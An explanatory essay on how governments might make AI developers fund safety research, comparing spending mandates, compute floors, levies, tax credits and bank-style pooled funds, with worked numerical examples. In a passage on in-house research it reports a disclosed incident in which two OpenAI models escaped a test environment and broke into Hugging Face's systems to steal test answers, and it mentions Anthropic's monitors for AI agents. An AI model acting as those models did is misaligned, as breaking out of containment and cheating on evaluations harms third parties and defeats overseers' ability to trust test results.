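# Safety levies and in-house spending mandates for AI developers

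## Two ways to make AI developers pay for safety research

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems. Researchers test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, study how it arrives at its answers, and look for training methods that keep it doing what its makers intend. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most advanced models, which decide how much to spend on it. A government that wants more has two main ways to make them pay. It can order each developer to do more safety research itself, or it can charge developers and give the money to researchers they do not control.

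A spending mandate is a rule that a developer must itself spend at least a set share of its budget on safety:

S ≥ r × B

S is the developer's own safety spending, B is its budget, and r is the share the rule sets. The budget can be money or compute, the computing power developers use to train, study and run their models. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Writing that into law would set r at one third.

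A safety levy is a compulsory charge on developers whose proceeds pay for safety work done by others:

L = t × base

L is what the developer owes and t is the rate. The government applies that rate to the levy base, which could be revenue, capital spending, chips or assessed risk. The money goes to an allocating body, which chooses the projects to fund. If several companies pay in, the body runs a pooled fund, much as deposit insurers hold money that banks have paid. Some pooled funds are voluntary, so they are not levies.

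The two can overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) includes a proposal for a minimum share of compute for safety research, which a company could also meet by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The donation option makes this mandate somewhat like a levy, though the company would presumably still choose the recipient.

### Why developers may spend too little

Developers already do safety research without a levy or a mandate, so either policy needs a justification. The usual one is that a developer pays the whole cost of a safety finding but keeps only part of the benefit, because rivals can copy the method and the public gains too.

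This can stop worthwhile work. Suppose, for example, that a technique for catching deceptive models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in accidents and lawsuits. Together they would save $200 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer will do it alone, because that would mean spending $100 million to save $40 million while its four rivals got the technique for free.

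Fixed costs make this worse. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) draws on the economics of accidents to argue that much safety research is a cost a firm bears once, before it sells anything. With more competitors in the market, each firm sells less and has fewer sales from which to recover that cost. Exploratory research has the largest spillovers, and Trout thinks AI safety still needs plenty of it, because fields such as the control of untrustworthy models are only a few years old.

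Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets users make sexual images of someone without their consent. The developer's accounts don't include the harm to the victim.

Trout expects competition to produce a lot of safety work on problems that drive customers away, such as chatbots inventing facts, because the firm that fixes them wins business. But a company that makes a rare catastrophe slightly less likely has little to show customers for it. As evidence that developers neglect this kind of safety, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and the disbanding of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to that problem over four years. Trout also cites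 a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research prioritised more, but this is weaker evidence because it measures researchers' preferences, not company spending. The best real-world test of the competition argument comes from pollution control, and it is inconclusive. One study found that firms in concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted that.

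Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formalises the argument with a different mechanism. One company builds a model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers, build products on it. The model's maker first chooses how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies add their own safety training before competing for customers. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, but the maker pays for all of its own safety work and gets only part of that extra value, so it may invest too little. Because the agencies compete with each other, they tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in the model, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the maker out of the market. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday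 errors, not catastrophes. The legal minimum also differs from a spending mandate in that it governs how safe the model is rather than how much the company spends.

Developers' current spending on safety research is hard to determine. Gan reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. Nobody knows the right figure, so 6% does not prove underspending. Gan also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no figure for safety compute.

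### A worked comparison

Take a hypothetical developer with a research budget of $10 billion, of which it spends $500 million, or 5%, on safety.

A 10% mandate forces the safety figure up to $1 billion. The company's own staff do all of the work.

A 5% levy on the research budget raises $500 million for outsiders. If the company doesn't change its own safety spending, the total again comes to $1 billion, half of it independent. But the company may cut its own safety spending because it is already paying the levy, which economists call crowding out. If it cuts 40 cents for every dollar of levy, its own spending falls by $200 million, to $300 million, and the total is $800 million, of which $500 million is independent.

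| Hypothetical case | In-house | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $500m | $0 | $500m |
| 10% mandate | $1,000m | $0 | $1,000m |
| 5% levy, no crowding out | $500m | $500m | $1,000m |
| 5% levy, 40 cents cut per dollar | $300m | $500m | $800m |

If c is the cut in in-house spending per levy dollar, the total is $500 million + L × (1 − c). At c = 1, the levy adds nothing to the total and only moves $500 million of work out of the company. At c = 0.4, the government could still reach $1 billion with a rate of about 8.3%, but the in-house team would shrink to roughly $167 million. That could be a bad trade if only the in-house team can see the unreleased models.

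The 40-cent figure is made up. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) comes closest to supporting it, warning that firms may treat a tax as a fee to pay rather than a reason to change their conduct. But that warning is about harmful activity in general, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

The mandate may also produce less than $1 billion of new safety research, because a company can meet a spending rule by relabelling other work as safety. This is unusually easy in AI, where work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. An auditor can check how many chips a project used much more easily than what the project was for. If $200 million of the newly declared safety work is really capability research, the mandate has also bought $800 million of safety research, none of it independent. I wouldn't assume that either scheme's shortfall is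 larger, so the sure difference between them is who does the work.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Whether a scheme produces independent research, and whether that research is good, depends largely on who pays, what the payment is based on, who collects the money, who chooses the projects, who has access to the models, and who can publish.

The choice of base affects who pays. Faivre and Cen want a base that officials can verify from records. If the levy is meant to discourage something, the base should also be a quantity the company can reduce. If it is meant to fund oversight, the base can be the scale of the activity that creates the need. Research budgets, the base in the example above, include safety research, so a developer that spent an extra dollar on safety would owe five cents more unless the law exempted safety spending. Chips are easier to count, but a charge on them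 would fall mostly on users other than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that the five developers with the most resources together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Companies may also pass a charge on to customers, or move their computing to a country without one.

A mandate also imposes a burden, though a less visible one, because compute moved into safety research has to come from something else. Gan's model compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from building stronger models. Customers lose service now if the compute comes from them. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays the day when the chips used for research become free to serve customers. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers does less harm. The reverse is true once research takes more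 than about 64% of compute. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers, so for a company like that, slowing capability research is the better choice in the model. The answer is the same whether Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 75% or 25%, but other assumptions can reverse it, such as how far a research cut delays progress and how customers value the service they lose. A mandate that sets only the safety share lets the company choose where the compute comes from.

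How a levy is collected affects how soon it can start and how hard it is to avoid. Faivre and Cen argue for using the tax system because tax authorities already know how to assess, audit and enforce, and companies already know how to file. A regulator can also collect directly from the firms it oversees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with its fees on tobacco companies. An in-house spending mandate requires no collection, but someone outside the company still has to check its accounts and what it labels as safety research.

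Earmarking protects the revenue from a levy by reserving it by law for a stated purpose. Without it, money from a safety levy can go into general revenue and be spent on roads. California's Proposition 56 of 2016, which raised tobacco taxes, directed part of the revenue to public programmes that included tobacco education in schools. The drawback of earmarking is that a legislature cannot easily move the money when needs change.

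The independence of safety research depends on who chooses the projects. Under a mandate, the developer chooses them and employs the researchers. Under a levy, an allocating body chooses them, which helps only if developers do not control that body in some other way. Capture occurs when a funder, regulator or researcher is steered towards the interests of the industry it depends on. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. Industry members of a grants committee may honestly prefer the questions that seem sensible from inside the industry, and a researcher who hopes for a second grant may, without being asked, drop work that is awkward for the industry. Companies can also lobby legislators earlier, while they are still drafting the levy.

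The allocating body also has to find enough good work to fund. This depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money it can turn into useful work in a given time. The hypothetical levy raises $500 million a year from one company, while Congress gave the US standards agency NIST at least $55 million for its AI research programmes in fiscal 2026. Grants can grow faster than the supply of trained people and compute. If outsiders could turn only half of the $500 million into useful research, the levy with crowding out would produce $300 million of in-house work and $250 million of outside work, only $50 million more in total than the company was spending before the levy. A developer under a mandate can expand its research more easily because it can reassign engineers and chips it already has.

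It also has access to unreleased models, internal data and training methods. Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems. That conclusion helps the company justify building such systems, but on many questions it is right, because outsiders cannot examine a model before release unless the developer lets them. Developers sometimes do. Globaia describes how METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, which would have been very hard to work out from public releases. A levy does not provide this access, so the law has to require it separately or researchers have to negotiate for it with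 the company they are studying.

That negotiation can extend to publication. An employer can withhold an in-house result because it is embarrassing, or for a good reason, such as when it describes a security hole that nobody has fixed. Either way, the other four developers in the $100 million example don't benefit from the finding. A mandate can require publication, as the AI Futures Project's proposal does, with limited exceptions. Outside researchers start with more freedom to publish, but a company that controls their access can ask to see the paper first.

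## Mandated spending inside the company: the one-third call and the compute floor

OpenAI made a pledge much like a spending mandate in July 2023, when it promised to put 20% of the compute it then had into controlling superhuman AI. The compute was for a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both had resigned by mid-May 2024, when Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research.

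Four days later, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the magazine cited sources who said the company never delivered the compute. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. A team member quoted by OODA Loop said that leaders often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, and that this helped push several people to resign. Leike wrote in a resignation post, quoted in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people on one side of a dispute, but Leike's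 is on the record and the accounts agree with one another.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, safety's share of compute would soon have been small, because the promise was based on the compute the company held in July 2023. If its compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. The pledge also set no minimum for any single year, and nobody outside OpenAI could count the chips. To avoid these problems, a legal floor would have to apply to current compute each quarter, with an outsider checking.

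In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton called for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The amount would rise as a company and its research budget grow. But the third is a share of money, not chips, and "ethical use" is probably broad enough to include work that has little to do with catastrophes.

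The effect of a safety mandate depends a good deal on whether it counts money or chips. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, while AI-driven research used about 12%, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But the company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A hypothetical developer that spends $8 billion a year on research chips and $2 billion on research staff, and gives safety 6% of the chips and 20% of the staff money, would spend $880 million on safety, or 8.8% of its budget. It could raise that share to a third mostly by hiring, but giving safety a third of its compute would mean finding much larger experiments to run.

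### The compute floor

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

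About a week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published its proposals for doing this inside the United States. The group spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative. One option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group would want strict limits of this kind in force once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. In the meantime it recommends a pilot with a minimum safety share of 5–20%.

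The customer floor accounts for most of the slowdown, and it lets companies earn money from chips they can no longer use for research. However, a developer could ask a friendly customer to generate training data and then buy it back. To close this loophole, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The 25% floor is an example, not a calculated figure like the economist Charles Jones's estimate of how much spending AI risk justifies. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter of that is about $1.4 billion every three months, and 5% is about $280 million. If safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute, it took at most 6% of all its compute, so a 25% floor would mean at least a fourfold increase. The 5% starting floor might require hardly any new compute from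 Anthropic, but the company would then have to publish the work.

### Publication in place of a safety test

An ordinary spending mandate gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to be bad at catching this because companies know far more about their projects than regulators do. Under its plan, auditors would therefore mainly check whether a company had published the code and results from the compute it counted towards the compute floor.

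A publication requirement makes it less profitable to disguise capabilities work as safety work. Suppose a training trick costs $50 million of compute to find and gives the company an $80 million edge over its rivals if it stays secret. A company that can label the work as safety and keep it secret gains $30 million. If it has to publish, rivals use the trick too, the edge disappears, and the company loses $50 million. Developers underinvest in safety because rivals can copy the results, but that copying also removes the incentive to mislabel other work as safety.

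Publication is a weaker deterrent when rivals cannot copy the result. A company could still gain by using its safety budget to find a technique that helps only the company with the most chips, or works only with its own architecture. Publication also doesn't make the research good, since a company could run enormous, uninformative experiments, publish everything and meet the floor. And when genuine safety work produces a capability advance, publication gives it to every competitor at once. The AI Futures Project allows for such by-products by assuming that spending 25% on safety speeds up capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly, which doubles the 5% that companies have left.

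Requiring publication may make the research less relevant. A company will not put its production code or newest algorithms into an experiment whose code it has to release. Its researchers would use older or simplified systems, and their findings might not hold for the models that matter most. That would remove much of the reason for doing the work in-house.

The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise that starts with a floor of about 5%, small enough that the group would accept the result even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish the results of every project, along with the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A researcher who wanted to hold back more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was published. Regulators would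 adjust these rules until companies were producing safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to 25%. Every exception weakens the deterrent a little, though, because a rival may not be able to use a published method without its code.

Foreign competitors can also read published research. The group thinks openness that leaks algorithmic secrets suits an international agreement better than a U.S.-only rule, so its domestic publication rule would cover only safety research.

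The option to donate compute to outside nonprofits makes the plan part mandate and part levy, with the levy paid in compute. Because of the publication rule, in-house work under the floor would expose some of a company's methods, so a secretive company may prefer to donate compute, which exposes none. The nonprofits would get computing power but not the unreleased models. They would also need enough people to use that much compute, since 5% of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter is about five times the $55 million minimum that Congress set for NIST's AI research in all of fiscal 2026. Because the plan has no body to allocate the compute, recipients would have reason to stay on good terms with the company.

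### Counting the compute

Auditors can enforce a floor only if companies keep usable records of what their chips do, and some don't. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its share offering, in which the company describes planning its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Yet Anthropic had published a first estimate of how its compute was split in September 2026, a month before it filed that statement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report three things, including how they allocate compute, and the company plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor the figures.

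*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Larsen and Romeo Dean, who also worked on the August plan, sets out how such accounts could work. Each company would log every job in a database with the GPU-hours it used and details such as its type, the user and the model. Auditors would adjust for different kinds of chip, sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. The scheme therefore needs a definition of capability research, which the August plan had tried to do without, but not a definition of good safety research.

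Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried hard to beat it, and that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the August plan leaves for capability research. It would matter less in their own example, which cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers.

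Monitoring is also hard to classify. Anthropic runs one system that can stop its AI agents before they take a dangerous action and another that reviews their work afterwards. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 the first blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, while the second flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Monitoring uses compute and makes the agents safer, but the company would do it without a mandate, and it can hardly publish transcripts full of private data. Counting monitoring toward the floor might therefore lead to very little new research, but excluding it would give companies a reason to skimp on it.

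Proposals also differ on when a floor should apply. The think tank IFP would have the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers or into safety. The AI Futures Project itself criticizes constant shares because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak, when it is least useful. In the long run it would prefer a cap on each company's risk, judged by outside assessors. But it thinks a government would find compute shares harder to abuse, because they apply to every company alike and depend less on an assessor's opinion.

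### Who gives up the compute

Gan's model compares two sources for the extra safety compute, capability research and customers. The AI Futures Project would take it from capability research.

In the model, a company divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. At full speed the split is 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. The pace of progress scales with the square root of research compute, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% of its original level. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, this delays the finish by only 4.1 months.

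Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which lowers the danger from then on. The monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk from having a model of a given strength in use for another month and k is the risk from each step to a stronger one. If H is the sum of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

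Gan then lets a regulator cut the services customers would have received during those 18 months by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth, and looks for the allocation with the lowest risk.

| Allocation in Gan's scenario | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute, constant split | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
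| Research gives up compute, constant split, when customers can never use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give up compute, mostly early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the front-loaded rule in the last row lowers it to about 14%. H falls by a little less than half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

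These percentages are not estimates of real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, a figure from the same example. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works well. If it is much less productive, carries over poorly to stronger models and speeds up capabilities, a constant 14.5% safety share lowers the risk only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

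What the model is good for is the choice between customers and research. It turns on how much compute customers could use once the company has finished its push to stronger models and no longer needs those chips for research. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, finishing is worth a lot to them. Delay is then expensive, and it's better to take the safety compute from customers now. If they could use less than that, slowing research costs them little, and research should give up compute too. (This is a different quantity from the 64% share of compute in research at which the answer flips the other way. The two numbers just happen to be close.)

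The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. When Gan lets the regulator cut customers' services by 34.5% instead of 11.5%, the threshold rises above 100%, and capability research is the better source of compute however much customers could use. The threshold also rises, to 240%, if each extra unit of service is worth much less to customers than the one before, and falls to 43% if it is worth nearly as much. Companies also divide their compute differently. By the estimates Gan cites, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. In the baseline, the 2024 share favors slowing research, and the 2025 share favors rationing customers unless they could not use the chips that research later frees. The AI Futures Project's 70% customer floor would require the same choice of every company in every year.

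Timing also matters in Gan's results because early safety work protects everything that comes after it. Most of the gain from 57.7% to 51% comes from putting safety first. The best rule starts safety at more than a third of compute and returns it to 5% by the time capabilities have covered half the distance. The AI Futures Project would start at 5% and raise the share. The two plans are compatible if the pilot ends before AI can automate software engineering, which is where Gan's model starts. If regulators were still testing the publication rule at that point, they would be keeping safety compute low in the months when it is most valuable in Gan's model.

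### What companies can study, and what they choose to

An in-house team has some advantages that a grant can't easily buy, such as the chance to study models that nobody else has. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders working only with public models could not have studied it. But in-house teams can still miss problems. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI afterwards "restricted" the prototype "from research access", so its own researchers could no longer study it either.

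In-house researchers also know things that nobody writes down, such as which training runs failed and which odd behaviours an engineer patched. They can also act on their findings quickly. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that uses its findings about how people use Claude to change the model's behaviour, create new evaluations and improve products. An outside group with the same finding would have to publish it and hope the company acted on it.

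The main counterargument is that companies choose research topics that suit their products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tested this by collecting the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to one topic.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
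|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgments of their answers | 31 |
| Interpretability | Working out what goes on inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Making models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Studying whether models try to gain power | 3 |
| Honesty | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
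| Safety by design | Building systems with, for example, formal proofs of safe behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing a model's skill at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Creating small examples of deception in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Managing risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI | Limiting the harm a hostile model could do | 0 |

The largest topic, training on human feedback, also has the clearest commercial use. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues looked at whether each topic helps a company's reputation, eases its compliance with regulation or makes its products more useful. They concluded that companies would probably go on neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which together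 had three of the 80 papers, and that these topics might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities. They did not list control of untrusted AI, even though it had no papers, so a lack of papers does not by itself prove that companies will remain uninterested in a topic.

The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private, for example when it would show attackers how to get round a defence. It ends in July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), found that the safety share of Anthropic's published work had been falling, though its author warned that the method treats every publication as equal. One commenter on the essay argued that no count of papers can reveal the real proportions, because labs publish so little of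 the research that improves their best models. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer compute logs, which would include the unpublished work.

If the 2024 pattern still holds, a mandate would mostly fund more of the work companies already choose to do. A compute floor may strengthen that pattern because it favors topics that use a lot of chips, and a formal proof about a system's design probably uses fewer chips than a large training experiment. A legislature could reserve part of the floor for neglected topics, but it would need officials who knew which topics those were, and it would have to keep the list up to date.

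### Paying developers to do more

Governments can also pay companies to do safety research instead of ordering them to. Haykel describes one such proposal, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, for a voluntary 25% tax credit on research into AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it had the year before, publish its findings with redactions for security, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The tax authorities would run the scheme and could consult NIST and other agencies on the definitions.

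The company would still do the research in-house, on topics it chose, and taxpayers would cover part of the cost. Besides alignment and security, eligible research includes data privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI, so a good deal of ordinary product work might qualify.

Haykel's worked example has a fictional developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. A true tax credit for a quarter of that research would take $10 million off the company's tax bill, but Haykel treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix pays no tax. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that would save Matrix only $2.1 million, or about five cents per dollar of research.

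The requirement that spending rise is meant to keep companies from collecting money for work they would have done anyway. But in the example, the credit applies to all qualifying research, not just the increase. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, $1 million of extra research would earn it a credit on the full $40 million. With a true credit, the government would give up $10 million to get $1 million of new work. A credit on the increase alone would cost the government $250,000, but that may be too little to change a company's plans.

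Even a true credit would leave some valuable work undone. A 25% credit would cut the cost of the $100 million technique for catching deceptive models to $75 million, which is still more than the $40 million that any one developer would save. The credit would have to exceed 60% before a single company went ahead alone. A 25% credit changes the decision only for projects that would repay the company between 75% and 100% of their cost, and those are likely to be the projects closest to its products.

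A developer that makes no profit owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit would be worth nothing to it in that year. Haykel suggests Congress could make the credit refundable, so that the government pays any unused portion in cash, or let companies sell it to others that owe tax.

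## Pools that banks pay into: deposit insurance, resolution funds and the Office of Financial Research

Spending floors and tax credits leave the money inside the company, while deposit insurance moves it into a shared fund. Since the 1930s, American banks have paid premiums to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, generally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The premiums go into the Deposit Insurance Fund, and a bank cannot withdraw what it has paid or choose which failures the money covers.

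### How the FDIC sets a premium

A bank's yearly premium is

P = r × (A − E)

where A is its average total assets, E is its average tangible equity (roughly, the shareholders' own money) and r is its rate. Subtracting equity leaves nearly everything the bank has borrowed, including money from lenders the FDIC doesn't insure. Before 2011 the FDIC charged premiums on domestic deposits alone. Congress widened the base in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. This moved part of the cost onto the biggest banks, which rely more on other kinds of borrowing.

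The rate depends on risk. According to the Kansas City Fed, established community banks start from rates between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The FDIC places each bank in that range using the bank's financial data and examiners' ratings.

A hypothetical community bank with $5 billion of assets and $500 million of tangible equity has an assessment base of $4.5 billion. It owes $2.25 million a year at 5 basis points and $14.4 million at 32. If the bank earns 1% on its assets, or $50 million, the difference is about a quarter of its profit, which gives its managers good reason to care about the examiners' judgment.

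In June 2026 the FDIC's board proposed cutting small banks' starting rates by 2 basis points and raising the asset limit for small banks from $10 billion to $30 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The hypothetical bank's bill would fall by $900,000, which is 40% of the lowest premium and 6% of the highest. Large banks' rates would fall by 1 basis point, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), and by up to one more if they prepared for their own failure, for example by sharing information.

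The FDIC also sets a target size for the fund, measured as a share of insured deposits. The target is 2%, and the legal minimum is 1.35%. RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) gives a balance of $145.3 billion in June 2025, or 1.36%, so the fund would have needed about $68 billion more to reach the target. The FDIC later reported a ratio of 1.42%.

The 2% figure is based on past crises. FDIC staff calculated that the fund would have needed a ratio of about 2% or a little more before both the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s and the one that began in 2008 to stay above zero without sharp increases in premiums. Premium rates fall automatically if the ratio passes 2%, and again if it passes 2.5%.

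After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected their depositors above the insurance limit, and the FDIC charged other banks for the cost through a special assessment. The rate was 3.36 basis points of uninsured deposits per quarter, excluding the first $5 billion, so a bank with $45 billion of uninsured deposits owed $13.4 million a quarter. The charge covered 115 banking organisations. In the eighth quarter the FDIC (2025) cut the rate to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting more than it had lost, and it promised to credit banks with any excess. Charging banks according to their uninsured deposits was sensible, because banks with many such deposits had the most to lose from a run. But the two banks that caused most of the loss had failed, so the surviving banks paid for it.

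### Europe's resolution fund and Britain's bank levy

The Single Resolution Board manages the European Union's Single Resolution Fund and can use it to keep a failing bank running while officials restructure it, normally after shareholders and creditors have taken losses. The fund's target size is at least 1% of covered deposits, meaning deposits under the insurance limit, across the 21 countries of the EU's banking union.

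The method for dividing the bill, which the European Commission specified, starts from the total to raise that year, T:

contribution = T × (the bank's base × its risk factor) ÷ (the sum of the same product for all banks)

The base is the bank's liabilities, minus its own funds and covered deposits. The risk factor runs from 0.8 for the safest banks to 1.5 for the riskiest. Very small banks pay a flat fee instead. Suppose the Board is raising €1 billion, the average factor is 1, and a bank has 1% of the total base. The bank pays €8 million if it is among the safest and €15 million if it is among the riskiest. When a bank becomes safer, its competitors cover part of what it used to pay, because the total is fixed. At the FDIC, a safer bank pays less and the fund collects less.

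The Single Resolution Fund took in €11.3 billion from 2,777 institutions in 2023, according to the Single Resolution Board's *Single Resolution Fund grows by €11.3 billion to reach € 77.6 billion*. Countries had first paid into separate national compartments, which the Board merged in steps. The fund held over €81 billion at the end of 2025. Because this met the target, the Board announced that banks would probably owe nothing for a third year in a row.

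Revenue from Britain's bank levy goes into the general budget rather than a dedicated pool, so the government can spend it on anything. Banks pay 0.10% on short-term liabilities and 0.05% on long-term ones, which gives them a reason to prefer funding that lenders can't withdraw overnight. The OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, estimates in *Bank levy* that the levy will raise £1.4 billion in 2025–26, about 0.1% of all government receipts. The government cut the rates in steps from 2016, when it added a surcharge on bank profits, and since 2021 it has no longer counted the worldwide balance sheets of banks based in Britain. A similar tax on AI developers would pay for safety research only if the government earmarked revenue for it.

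### What carries over to AI

Some of this would work for AI. Just as one bank's failure can start runs at others, a serious accident at one AI developer would probably drive customers away from all of them and bring emergency rules. A rate that rises with risk rewards careful firms, and the money leaves the firm whether or not its managers like how the pool spends it. The proposed discount for large banks that prepare for failure also suggests a partial answer to the access problem. A law could reduce the levy for developers that let researchers they didn't choose study their unreleased models.

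The biggest difference is that a safety levy would fund research, while these pools cover losses. The Deposit Insurance Fund also covers the FDIC's running costs, including its examiners. An insurer can estimate how much money it needs and stop collecting when it has enough, as the Single Resolution Board has done. A research fund has no such target. If it stopped collecting for three years, it would have to spend its reserves or lay off researchers, who would be hard to hire back.

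Pricing AI risk would also be much harder. More than 500 American banks have failed since 2008, so the FDIC can see which kinds of bank failed and charge similar banks more. Examiners' ratings involve judgment, but the FDIC can check whether poorly rated banks fail more often. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so risk-based fees for AI developers would depend mostly on evaluators' opinions, with few outcomes to check them against. Developers would also have an incentive to dispute every rating, since the regulator couldn't point to past failures to justify it.

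A pool also can't repair every kind of loss. The FDIC can replace a depositor's lost money, but it's hard to see how a payout from a fund could make up for a permanent loss of control over AI.

### A levy that pays for research

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) is the closest match in finance to an AI safety levy, because large financial companies pay for it and it produces data and analysis. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* traces it to the 2008 crisis, when senior officials discovered how little they knew about the financial system, particularly outside ordinary banks. Congress created the OFR within the Treasury through the Dodd-Frank Act. Its main job is to support the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs.

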